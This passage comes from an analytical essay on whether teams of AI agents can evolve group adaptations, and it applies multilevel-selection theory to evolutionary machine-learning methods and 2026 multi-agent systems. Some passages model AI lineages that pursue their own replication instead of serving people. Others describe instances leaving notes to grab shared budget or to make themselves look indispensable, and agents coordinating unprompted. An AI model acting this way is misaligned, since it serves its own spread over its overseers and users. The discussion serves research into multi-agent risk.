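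If the firm always builds a team from copies of one checkpoint, the non-sharer's teammates are all non-sharers too, and it leaves two copies. If the firm divides a team's copies equally among its members, the non-sharer leaves five. Either way, it does worse than the sharers in other teams, so the score for teams correctly predicts that sharing will persist.

The fourth link fails under repression because a better group may need several new variants at once. Suppose teams would do best with two specialised writers and two specialised checkers, but all existing teams contain only generalists, and a team with a single specialist does worse. Each kind of specialist then disappears before the two can end up in the same team, and the teams stay below their optimum. In a clonal group, one variant that can fill both roles is enough. Okasha and Paternotte doubt that this difference matters much,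 because an improved organism may also need several mutations at once, and Grafen assumed that these could occur together.

### One queen and many workers

The biologist William Morton Wheeler used the word "superorganism" in 1911 for insect colonies whose queens reproduce while workers do other jobs. The 2009 model left out this division into classes. Twyman and Gardner (2026) added it in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* by giving each colony one queen and some sterile workers. Because only the queen can reproduce, there can be no selection within the colony, and all six links hold even if the colony isn't a clone.

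Relatedness still matters if the workers' genes affect what the colony does. Suppose a gene makes workers build better nests. A colony with such workers does well, but its queen can pass the gene on only if she carries it too. If the queen and workers are unrelated, the fifth link remains trivially true, because it correctly predicts no change. Any relatedness above zero lets selection improve the workers' contribution. If the queen's genes alone determine the colony's traits, relatedness makes no difference, because the workers are then just an extension of the queen.

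Few real colonies satisfy the assumptions. A single queen monopolises reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many species, workers can lay male eggs or a colony has several queens. If there is any selection within the colony, all six links fail.

Twyman and Gardner also suggest a way to restore the fourth link under repression. They introduce rare groups that are already complete, as if a colony had migrated from elsewhere, instead of rare individuals. This assumption is easier to justify for AI than for most animals, because a developer can assemble a new team of two writers and two checkers in one step.

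### Is the condition too strict?

No real group is completely free of internal selection, so the condition seems to exclude every group in nature. Clarke's *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* describes a rival proposal that Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson made in 2011. They call a trait a group adaptation if it evolved because group selection dominated, which Clarke takes to mean that group selection supplied more than half of the total force of selection. In the original example of the two teams, selection between teams outweighed selection within them. If sharing had evolved under those conditions, Sober and Wilson could call it a group adaptation, but Gardner and Grafen could not.

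Gardner and Grafen reply that the theory of individual adaptation relies on idealisations too. It assumes unbiased inheritance, for example, although variants like the mouse's *t* violate this assumption. Biologists still use the theory very successfully because such cases are exceptions. Similarly, they can speak of group adaptation where selection within groups has a negligible effect. In honeybee colonies, workers destroy most of one another's eggs, so most of the colony's traits make sense as ways of increasing its fitness.

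This reply makes the condition usable but doesn't specify how much selection is negligible. Sober and Wilson give a threshold, but it is suited to identifying what made a particular trait spread. Gardner and Grafen want to know whether we can predict a group's other traits by asking what would be best for the group. Having just over half of selection act between groups isn't enough for that. In the example where sharing means giving up two copies, asking what is best for the team gives the wrong prediction.

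Each side has also accused the other of incoherence. Sober and Wilson attributed four claims to Gardner and Grafen:

- Adaptation at a level requires selection at that level.
- It also requires that there be no selection at the level below.
- Individuals always bear adaptations.
- Groups sometimes do.

If a group is adapted, the third claim implies that its individuals are adapted too. The first claim then implies that selection acts on the individuals, and the second that the group can't be adapted, which contradicts the assumption.

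Clarke resolves the contradiction by separating two meanings of "selection on individuals". It can mean selection among the members of one group, or selection among all the individuals in the population. In a population of clonal groups, individuals in one group may leave more offspring than individuals in another, even though no individual has a heritable advantage over the other members of its group. The claims are consistent if the third concerns selection across the whole population and the others concern selection at particular levels. But Clarke admits that this is a radical reinterpretation, and Gardner and Grafen don't offer it.

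Gardner and Grafen argue that policing can't be a group adaptation, because mechanisms that suppress conflict must exist before a group can have adaptations. They explain egg-eating by honeybee workers as an adaptation of the individual worker, which favours its closer relatives. Sober and Wilson reply with the example of an animal that lowers its own fitness by punishing cheats. Selection within the group works against such punishment, so it can spread only because groups with punishers do better. Clarke notes that treating policing as a group adaptation is paradoxical only if one already accepts Gardner and Grafen's definition of group adaptation.

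### Links that hold for the wrong reason

Okasha and Paternotte accept the method but object that it counts some groups as adapted when only their members are. For example, Gardner and Grafen's links hold for a clone of aphids that live side by side and never interact, because the aphids are genetically identical. If one such clone outbreeds another, this is most likely because its members are individually better adapted, and Williams would have refused to call that a group adaptation.

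Contextual analysis separates the effect of a member's own trait from the effect of its group's average. It normally detects the difference, but it can't in a clonal group, because each member's trait equals the group's average. Okasha and Paternotte therefore ask what would happen if some members had a different version of the gene. If fitness then depended on which version a member carried, the members' fitness had been equal only because their genes were the same. If fitness stayed equal, some mechanism must have been equalising it, and the links held for the right reason.

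A developer could run this test on a team whose members all use one checkpoint by giving one member a better or worse checkpoint. If the firm still copies the team as a whole, the members share a fate. If it instead copies the changed member more or less often than its teammates, the members had been copied equally often only because they were equally good.

Gardner and Grafen prefer to measure group selection with the between-group term of the Price equation because they hold that this term drives group adaptation. Okasha and Paternotte prove that contextual analysis can state equally well the conditions under which the links between selection and optimization hold, and hold for the right reason. Group adaptation is therefore no reason to prefer the Price equation.

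Clonality and repression are also less similar than they look. Under the first and third links, no gene is expected to change in frequency. This could apply only to genes present in the population, or to any gene that might be present. Clones can differ in how many offspring they have, for instance because some get more help than others. No existing gene gains from this within the group, since the clones all have the same genes. But a new gene would gain if it happened to be in the clones that got the most help.

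| What "no gene" covers | Clonal groups | Competition repressed |
|---|---|---|
| Genes actually present | Links 1 to 5 hold | Link 5 fails |
| Any possible gene | Links 1 and 3 fail unless clones have equal fitness | Links 1 to 5 hold |

(The table accepts Okasha and Paternotte's defence of the fourth link and assumes that a clonal group's fitness depends only on its genes.) The fifth link can fail under repression because groups may differ in fitness while gene frequencies stay the same. Suppose some groups contain only type A, some only type B, and some equal numbers of both, and the mixed groups are the fittest. If the two pure groups do equally well, neither type becomes more common.

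Okasha and Paternotte don't say which reading is better. The broader one seems safer for AI, because a developer can give instances a lasting memory at any time. Differences in the instances' success that had no evolutionary effect before could then start to have one.

### Unity of purpose

A group might have one adaptation and still not be much like an agent. Okasha set a higher standard in 2018 with the concept of a type-1 agent, which Prieto describes as a unit whose many adaptive traits work together towards a single overall goal. (Type-2 agency attributes agency to evolution itself.) Gardner and Grafen similarly say that an organism looks designed only because all its adaptations seem to serve the same purpose.

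An ant colony can fail to behave like one agent maximizing its fitness even when its workers are sterile. A queen and her workers both benefit from a well-defended nest, but they may benefit from different ratios of sons to daughters among the young. Gardner and Grafen conclude that sterile workers aren't sufficient for a superorganism. Sterile workers aren't necessary either, because a clonal group can qualify even if all its members reproduce. Twyman and Gardner add that conflict over the sex ratio can harm the colony in ways unrelated to that ratio.

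Sober and Wilson's view suggests the reply that adaptations at different levels can serve different purposes at the same time. A colony's defences could be a group adaptation even if its sex ratio results from conflict among its members. This seems right about single traits. It is reasonable to require unity of purpose before calling a colony an agent, but a group can have an adaptation without it.

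To apply Okasha's standard to an AI team, we would have to look at several traits together. A team's division of labour, its handover notes and its use of computing time might all make the developer more likely to copy the whole team. If the handover notes instead made one member look indispensable, so that the developer copied only that member, the team would have some useful traits but no single purpose.

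### Are instances of one checkpoint clones?

Instances of a checkpoint have identical weights, so they satisfy the clonality condition exactly with respect to weights. They also resemble the workers of a colony with one queen, because only the checkpoint produces instances. If the weights alone determine what the instances do, then the instances are an extension of the checkpoint, just as workers are an extension of a queen who alone controls what they do.

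Identical weights don't guarantee harmony, however. Instances can differ in other ways, and only some of these differences are open to selection.

| What differs | How it can set instances against one another | What selection could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Context | One instance bargains for a buyer and another for a seller | Nothing, if the context disappears when the task ends |
| Memories saved as notes | One instance's notes tell later ones to claim most of a shared budget | The notes, if later instances inherit some of them more often than others |
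| Separate rewards that update the shared weights | Training teaches the model to take credit for a teammate's work | Whole checkpoints, if the developer trains several and keeps the best |
| Separate rewards that decide which fine-tuned copies survive | Copies gain by making their rivals look worse | The copies, which no longer have identical weights |

The buyer's and the seller's instances are opponents, but neither can gain an evolutionary advantage over the other by winning, so their conflict is not evidence of selection within the group. The links concern reproductive success, and instances with a common reproductive interest may still have opposed tasks.

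When instances are rewarded separately but the rewards all update one set of weights, training can make the instances compete without creating selection among them. No instance gains an evolutionary advantage over the others, but all later instances may cooperate less well. To tell whether such a group would behave like one agent, a developer therefore has to check what the training rewarded as well as whether the weights are identical.

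Saved notes are a more serious exception to clonality. If notes that increase their own author's later access to computing time spread through a team, selection is acting within the team, and the six links no longer hold for the team as a whole. Notes that help the team raise a different problem if the developer founds new teams from the checkpoint alone. Like the nest-building genes of workers unrelated to their queen, these notes may make one team very successful, but its offspring start without them.

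### Shared interests without shared action

We might expect the members of a unified group to act alike. Lo and Zhao's model of interacting human and AI populations shows why this can be a mistake. A lineage in the model is a set of instances with the same heritable policy, such as those of one model family. Its policy is the probability *f* that an instance will spend a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people. Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it does this and self-directed if it puts everything into its own replication. (They define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, so one large deployed model may count as several.)

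Each generation (one cycle of training and deployment) has a probability *p* of a shock that hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in the weights or a power failure. After a shock, the lineage may be able to restore some instances itself. Suppose that people also restore instances, but only aligned ones (perfect targeting), and that they don't reward alignment in normal times. Let *k* be the lineage's capacity to restore instances, as a fraction of the human capacity.

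Selection in this model favours the policy with the highest expected log growth. Simple averages are misleading because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that grows by 10% in each of 19 generations and then loses 90% in the twentieth has an average growth factor of 1.05 but ends at about 61% of its original size. Adding the logarithms of the growth factors gives a negative total, which correctly indicates the decline. Gardner and Grafen's objective function was expected reproductive success, though they acknowledged that other objectives might be worth trying.

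If the instances act independently, a fraction *f* of a large lineage is aligned in every generation. Leaving out a constant, its expected log growth is

*p* log(*k* + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

The first part is what alignment gains after a shock, and the second is what it costs in normal times. Growth is highest at

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*k*,

or at 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. Alignment works like insurance, so it is worth more when shocks are common and less when it is expensive or when the lineage can recover without help.

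Now suppose that all the instances in a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage can no longer insure itself by having some of each. It grows fastest by always being aligned or never being aligned, and always being aligned is better if

*p* log((1 + *k*)/*k*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*) > 0.

The table uses a shock probability of 0.05 and an alignment cost of 0.1. The gains are in expected log growth per generation, compared with a lineage that is never aligned.

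| Self-restoration as a fraction of human restoration | Best aligned share if instances act independently | Gain from that share | Best aligned share if instances act together | Gain from full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 0.042 | 100% | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 0.006 | 0% | −0.027 |

These numbers are illustrative. Lo and Zhao have no failure records for estimating the shock probability, and 0.05 is the top of the range they assume in their main calculations. With these values, a coordinated lineage switches from full alignment to none when self-restoration exceeds about 0.156 of human restoration, while an independent lineage keeps some alignment until about 0.526.

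Small mistakes in targeting can also affect independent and coordinated instances very differently. Suppose self-restoration is 0.1 and people restore 90% of aligned instances and 10% of self-directed ones. The best share for independent instances falls from 40.5% to about 26%, while coordinated instances go from full alignment to none.

In this model, all the instances in a lineage have the same reproductive interest, whether or not they act together, because they share one heritable policy. Between shocks, a self-directed instance replicates more than an aligned one, but its offspring are no more likely to be self-directed, so self-direction doesn't spread within the lineage. If instances could inherit the choice to be self-directed or aligned, for instance through saved notes, self-directed instances would become more common between shocks, and the lineage's instances would no longer all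 have the same reproductive interest.

In the first row of the table, a lineage in which 40.5% of instances serve people outgrows one in which all of them do, even though it may look divided. Under those conditions, selection would favour independence if lineages differed heritably in how closely their instances coordinate. Unanimous behaviour is thus poor evidence that selection has adapted a lineage as a whole. Coordination on a smaller scale needn't reduce growth in the same way. If a lineage consists of many teams that each act as one but independently of the others, about 40.5% of the teams can be aligned at any time, and the lineage keeps its insurance.

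## At what level does machine learning select when it evolves teams?

Lo and Zhao's lineages exist only in equations, but machine-learning researchers have been evolving teams of real programs since the 1990s, and anyone can read the rules they use to choose which programs survive. We can find the level at which a method selects by checking what varies and what the method scores, copies and discards. Scoring and copying often happen at different levels, as when a method scores a whole team and then copies only one of its members.

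### Copying the better network

Training a neural network involves hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the size of each training step, that training itself doesn't change. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to adjust these settings while several networks train in parallel:

1. Each network starts with its own weights and its own randomly chosen hyperparameters.
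2. It trains in the usual way for a while, and a program then measures how well it does at the task the researchers care about.
3. The program compares it with the rest of the population. If it is doing badly, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better network.
4. The program changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, or draws new ones, and training continues from the copied weights.

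The rule for the third step can vary. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) describes one in which the top 20% of networks replace the bottom 20%.

A toy example from the 2017 paper shows why copying helps. A model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0.9, and its score is

1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²).

Training shrinks only *a* with one setting and only *b* with another. A model that keeps the same setting throughout never gets much above 0.4. But if a model copies weights in which *a* has already shrunk and then trains with the setting that shrinks *b*, it can approach the maximum of 1.2. Because the model copies trained weights, this is Lamarckian evolution as well as selection.

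Selection acts on individual networks. The population improves as a whole, but nothing copies it and it doesn't compete with other populations. Its members need not interact, except when one overwrites another.

### Teams that last for one match

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used the same method to train agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. They trained 30 agents together. For each match, a program picked four agents of similar skill and split them into two teams of two.

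Agents that trained only on wins and losses learned nothing, because a single result didn't show which of thousands of actions had helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Ordinary training taught an agent to earn more of these rewards, and selection adjusted the rewards themselves to favor agents whose teams won.

From time to time, the program compared two agents by estimating how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. A 70% threshold on this estimate determined whether the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied reward or hyperparameter then had a 5% chance of changing by a fifth.

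The program compared imaginary teams of clones, but it estimated their chances of winning from matches between mixed teams and copied agents one at a time. The real teams broke up after five minutes. Like the clusters of caterpillars, they affected which members reproduced but had no offspring teams, so this is MLS1.

Because partners changed, an agent that worked well with only one teammate would usually have been paired with another, so selection favored agents that could work with almost anyone. The trained agents could even cooperate with people. After 12 hours of practice, two professional game testers won only 25% of games against a pair of them. By the earlier test for export of fitness, each agent needs a team but not a particular one.

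The agents learned some habits that look cooperative, such as defending their base and, for a time, following a teammate who was carrying the flag. But a defender gets the same credit for a win as the teammate who scores, so an agent that defends won't necessarily leave fewer copies of itself.

### A population for each role

The 30 agents belonged to one population, so any of them could replace any other. In cooperative coevolution, each role has its own population. If a team consists of a writer and a checker, checkers compete only with other checkers. In *Cooperative Coevolution*, Potter and De Jong describe the populations as cooperating species. They want useful parts to emerge without anyone designing them by hand. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning via Cooperative Coevolution* (2024) credits them with the first algorithm of this kind.

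A checker is only part of a solution, so the program can't score it alone. *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithm for Learning Bayesian Network Structures* (2013) explains that the program combines each candidate with a member of every other population and gives it the whole team's score. The program then breeds from the highest-scoring candidates in each population.

This makes it hard to work out how much each member contributed to a shared result, which is called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose two writers are each paired with three checkers, and the pairs score as follows.

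| Checker | Score with writer A | Score with writer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Careless | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Specialist in A's shorthand | 12 | 2 | 7 |

If the careless checker happens to work with A and the careful one with B, the careless one scores 9 and the careful one 5, so the program keeps the wrong checker. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) describes a common remedy of testing each candidate in several random teams. The careful checker then has a higher average score than the careless one.

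However, averaging also eliminates the specialist, even though A and the specialist are the best pair. The program could instead test every checker with the best writer found so far, as Potter and De Jong's first algorithm did with its partial solutions. The specialist would then win if that writer was A, but could lose if another writer was ahead at the time. Copying whole pairs would avoid this problem by keeping A and the specialist together.

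Cooperative coevolution scores teams but copies members individually, each within its own population, so it is also a form of MLS1. Its members are useless alone because the designer divided the task into roles before evolution started, so their dependence on each other isn't export of fitness.

### Clonal and mixed teams of robots

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared selection on individuals with selection on teams in otherwise similar populations. It simulated small wheeled robots that collected tokens in a square arena and pushed them to one wall. A 256-bit genome set the connections in each robot's neural network.

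Each population had 100 teams of ten robots. In clonal teams, all ten robots had the same genome, and in mixed teams, teammates were no more alike genetically than robots from different teams. Robots or teams with more points had a proportionally better chance of becoming parents. The program swapped segments between the two parents' genomes 5% of the time and gave each bit a 5% chance of flipping, so about 13 bits changed in each copy.

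| Teams | Selection | How the program made a new team |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal | Individual | It chose two robots by their own points, made one genome from theirs and copied it to ten robots |
| Clonal | Team | It chose two teams by their total points, made one genome from theirs and copied it to ten robots |
| Mixed | Individual | For each of the ten places, it chose two robots by their own points and made a genome from theirs |
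| Mixed | Team | For each of the ten places, it chose two teams by their total points, picked a random robot from each and made a genome from theirs |

The researchers tried all four procedures on three tasks, with 20 runs of 300 generations for each combination.

| Task | Tokens | Who got the points | Which teams did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Six small ones, which one robot can move | One point to the robot that moved the token | Mixed teams under individual selection |
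| Cooperation | Four large ones, which take at least two robots | One point to every robot in the team | Clonal teams, under either kind of selection |
| Costly cooperation | Six small and four large | As above for each size | Clonal teams, under either kind of selection |

The mixed teams had an advantage on the first task because their population contained 1,000 genomes, while the clonal population contained 100. When the researchers made the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome equal, mixed teams under individual selection did about as well as clonal teams.

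On the second task, the best clonal teams scored up to 70% higher than the mixed ones. Credit assignment explains part of this gap, because a robot that never touched a large token got the same point as the two that moved it. When Waibel and colleagues gave those two robots five points each instead of giving every robot one, individual selection worked better than team selection in mixed teams, but clonal teams still did best. They suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it has to coordinate with nine different partners and gets new ones every generation.

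In the third task, a large token earned the team ten points in total and a small one earned it one, but the robot that moved the token got one point in either case. A robot that collected small tokens also got a point whenever its teammates moved a large one, so it ended up with more points than they did.

Mixed teams under individual selection mostly collected small tokens. Clonal teams under either kind of selection, and mixed teams under team selection, collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, so costly cooperation evolved in all three cases. However, mixed teams collected no more points overall under team selection than under individual selection.

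A further experiment shows that the scoring rule was responsible. The researchers evolved mixed teams under individual selection. For the first 300 generations they rewarded only the carriers, and the robots came to prefer large tokens. They then went back to rewarding every member. By generation 500, the robots preferred small tokens and the teams' total scores had fallen significantly. Cooperation didn't vanish completely, probably because the simple networks couldn't reliably distinguish large tokens from small ones.

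### Did those teams reproduce?

"Team selection" meant different things for clonal and mixed teams. A new clonal team got its whole genome from one or two parent teams, so successful teams founded teams that resembled them. This is MLS2, which counts the new teams that each team founds. Every team had ten robots, so counting new robots instead would have ranked the teams in the same way. Selecting individual robots rather than whole teams also made little difference for clonal teams, because the ten identical robots' chances of being selected added up to their team's chance.

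The program chose two old teams for each of the ten places in a new mixed team, so the new team could have ancestors in as many as 20 old teams. No old team was its parent, and any combination that had made an old team successful disappeared. Team selection on mixed teams was therefore MLS1. It was also inefficient, because a good genome could be in a bad team and a bad genome could benefit from good teammates. Mixed teams evolved by team selection did worst on the first task, and Waibel and colleagues advise against the procedure for cooperative tasks that don't require specialization.

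Clonal teams can meet the formal conditions for group adaptation without having any group adaptations. Like the non-interacting aphids discussed earlier, the robots in the first task worked alone, so a clonal team did well only because each robot was good at moving tokens. The preference for large tokens is better evidence of a group trait, because its benefit depended on teammates having the same preference.

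Neither kind of team had specialized members. Waibel and colleagues mention earlier studies that encoded a whole team in one genome, with each robot using a different section. The members of such a team can do different jobs, like the cells of a body, while the program still copies the team as a unit. This form of selection is MLS2 without uniform members, and it would preserve the writer and the specialist checker as a pair.

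### Archives of agents and programs

Much recent work keeps a language model's weights fixed and evolves the code or instructions around it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a single coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that let it use tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive. An agent's chance of being chosen rose with its test score and fell with the number of working children it already had. The parent examined the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code.

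The system discarded any child that didn't run or could no longer edit code, and it archived all the others, even those with low scores, so a poor agent could have an important descendant many rounds later. The agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents improved less when the researchers removed the archive or had the original agent make all the changes.

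A child inherits the code of one agent, so selection acts on single agents. But one feature that appeared was a form of peer review. If an agent's code makes several instances check one another's work, then copying the code creates a new group that works the same way. Such an agent would be a small collective, and its reproduction would count as MLS2.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors, scores a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this score guides the search towards agents whose lineages improve. The score resembles Harris's lineage exponent. Scoring clades doesn't make them units of selection, since the system still extends a clade one agent at a time.

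In another successor, Hyperagents, the procedure that modifies the agents can itself be modified, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The original system used fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. When a lineage can change how it makes variants, its heredity can evolve, as a virus's can.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs to solve a given problem, not AI agents. A language model proposes changes to candidate programs, and the system tests the results and keeps an archive to build on. The language model is a source of mutations, and selection among the programs doesn't affect how many descendants the model has.

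*Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system that evolves two populations, one of agents and one of solvers, which are working parts of a program. In each round, several agents start from the same solvers, and each produces a new solver and a revised version of itself. The system then ranks the agents by how much they add to the existing solvers. The shared starting point makes it easier to credit each agent for its own work. But the system scores and revises agents individually, so the ensemble as a whole has no offspring.

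### Teams of language-model agents

Systems that revise whole teams seem more likely to select at the level of the team. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that supervises a team and redesigns it when progress stops. This supervisor can change the members' roles, how they work together and how they keep records. The next team inherits a shared set of files containing the code, the lessons learned and the supervisor's earlier decisions.

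The main test was to write a fast program for one step in running a large language model. A single agent's program ran at 0.51 times the speed of an expert-written program, and the evolving teams' program ran at 0.74 times with the same token budget. With a larger budget and after more than 100 team designs, the teams' program was about 1.2 times as fast as the expert program in production use, and it was faster on 36 of 47 workloads. The results are promising, but the researchers ran each setting only twice and reported the better run.

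However, Cao and colleagues state that their method uses no population. Each team has one successor, so selection has no rival teams to act on. The supervisor also does not simply keep whatever scores best, as in the example of the lock. The second team's program was less than half as fast as the first's, but it was the first to correctly use a difficult and potentially much faster type of instruction, and later teams built on it.

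Other systems also revise teams without breeding them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) presents the evolution of whole teams as an extension of population-based methods. But its main example, EvoMAC, uses failed tests to identify which agents caused a problem and then rewrites their instructions. The survey compares this procedure to ordinary neural-network training.

*EvoTeam* (2026) maintains a collection of teams, which is closer to a population. It revises a team's membership and its rules for working together based on experience. The rules stay with the team, but agents keep the skills they acquire and can use them in other teams. A useful rule could therefore give one team a lasting advantage, but a useful skill can spread to rival teams. For the rules to evolve by MLS2, successful teams would also have to found new teams that inherited their rules, and revising an existing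 team doesn't create new ones.

A revised team might also improve because it uses more computing power, not because its members work together better. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting all model calls, communication and delay, and checking whether new roles change which mistakes the team catches. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) compares an evolving team with the same team before it evolved, and with a single agent that has the same tools and budget. These comparisons can show that revision helps, but not that selection among teams caused the improvement. Showing that would require a second set of teams in which a developer chose at random which ones to copy.

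Merging turns several models into one instead of organising them as a team. If a developer tries many ways of combining the same models and keeps the best result, selection acts on the merged checkpoints. Nobody can copy one parent's share of a simple average, because different parents can produce the same average, as 4 and 6 or 3 and 7 both give 5. Merging therefore ends competition between the parents' contributions inside the new model. But the original files usually remain, and developers can still copy them separately.

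### Which methods select teams?

| Method | What varies | What the method scores | What it copies | What it discards | Level of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Weights and hyperparameters | A single network | A single network | The weights of weak networks | Single networks |
| Capture the Flag | The same, plus internal rewards | An agent, by its teams' results | A single agent | The weaker agent's network and settings | Agents in temporary teams (MLS1) |
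| Cooperative coevolution | Candidates for each role | A complete team | Members, within their own population | Members with low scores | Members in temporary teams (MLS1) |
| Mixed robot teams | Each robot's genome | Robots or teams | Genomes of single robots | The whole old generation | Robots in teams (MLS1) |
| Clonal robot teams | Each team's genome | Robots or teams | One genome for a whole new team | The whole old generation | Teams (MLS2) |
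| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | A single agent | One agent's code | Children that can't run or edit code | Single agents |
| *Evolving Agent Teams* | Roles, coordination and records | The current team's progress | Shared files | The old team's organisation | No selection among teams |

At least one of these methods has produced a trait that benefits a team but disadvantages its members, if we measure disadvantage by points. In the third task, the robots that moved large tokens got fewer points than teammates that collected small ones. The answer could change if we measured disadvantage differently.

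If altruism has to leave an individual with fewer descendants than its teammates, the robots don't provide an example. In clonal teams, every member had the same genome, so no genome could outcompete another within the team. In mixed teams under team selection, the program picked parents at random from a successful team, so a robot that moved large tokens was as likely to be a parent as one that didn't. Gardner and Grafen expect group adaptation under these two conditions, clonality and the repression of competition. In mixed teams under individual selection, moving large tokens did reduce a robot's descendants relative to its teammates', and the behavior declined.

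In Cao and colleagues' study, one language-model agent had a role that looks like sacrifice, but a supervisor designed the role, and failing in it didn't reduce the agent's chances of leaving copies. The supervisor assigned the agent to a hard problem and barred it from working on the main program. The agent only confirmed that the approach wouldn't work, while its teammate, now free of the problem, raised the program's speed by 44%.

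Copying whole teams can't produce a sacrifice in this stricter sense, because teammates then leave equal numbers of copies. For such a sacrifice to evolve, the program would have to copy team members separately, and cooperative members would have to work mostly with one another, as in team A of the earlier computing-time example. Waibel and colleagues note that in biology, cooperation can evolve in partly related groups despite the disadvantage to the cooperator, but they didn't include such groups in their experiments.

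## Would a group of cooperating AI agents be a Darwinian individual?

Researchers designed those methods to evolve something, but most large groups of AI agents exist because somebody wants a job done and one instance would take too long. Of everything in an AI population, these groups look the most like organisms, because their members divide up the work, exchange messages and keep common records. This resemblance doesn't settle whether they reproduce.

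### Groups at work in 2026

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 instances of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no manager, and each claimed a task by putting a file in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same one, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. The team cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system, although on one family of processors it needs an existing compiler for one step.

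The members of this team came and went much as the cells of a body do. Nearly 2,000 sessions filled the 16 places, about 125 in each, and every session began with no memory of the earlier ones. A new session had to work out the state of the project from its progress notes, which Carlini had told the agents to keep up to date. The division of labour was more fragile. When the agents started compiling the core of Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so Carlini had to write a new test that gave different agents different bugs to fix.

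OpenAI ran a much larger group for a shorter time. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smoothly moving fluid could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, which a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents reached 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI had divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove one answer and others the opposite. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

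A larger number of agents doesn't always mean a larger group. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That count covers a whole workplace and doesn't show how many of the agents worked together or for how long. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes one arrangement at the company, in which agents sort feedback, write code, review changes and report on progress. People set the goals, and each agent has its own task and schedule. People and agents work in the same message threads, so any of them can continue what another began.

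### Why coordination isn't enough

According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents coordinated without being asked to during an evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that a group of agents could acquire goals or capabilities that no single member has, which it calls emergent agency. It lists selection pressures as a separate risk factor, which makes sense here because a group could briefly pursue a goal of its own and then disband before selection could act on groups like it.

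A jury is similar. Twelve people hear the evidence together, argue and reach one verdict. They may do this very well, but they disband afterward, and the court draws the next jury from the same pool by the same rules regardless of how well they did. Some juries do better than others, but juries have no offspring, so good ones don't become more common.

Teams of agents often work this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool in which one agent plans how to answer a user's question and creates others to search in parallel. By the earlier test for offspring, the teams that answer different questions are siblings, and their common parent is the planning agent's initial instructions. One team's success doesn't affect the next team unless the developers revise those instructions.

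OpenAI's effort is a harder case, because one group's success affected other groups. Nearly 100 agents had settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. But a person working alone could also have used that mathematical result. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents also adopted the Euler group's way of working, and the group that found the Navier–Stokes proof was about 100 times as large.

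Agents can also influence later models without being their ancestors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the nonprofit METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believe that help from AI explains much of the increase. The agents that helped have affected the next generation of models, but this kind of influence doesn't require the new models to inherit the agents' traits, as reproduction does.

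### What could a group pass on?

A group that dissolves can still have offspring if something carries its traits to a later group. The simplest way is to copy the team's configuration. Some engineers at Anthropic keep written rosters of what each person and agent on a team does, and Carlini's setup consists mainly of a prompt, a loop that restarts the agents and the rule for claiming tasks. A computer can copy such files exactly. Much of their content describes traits of the group, since a rule about who reviews whose work can't apply to an agent on its own.

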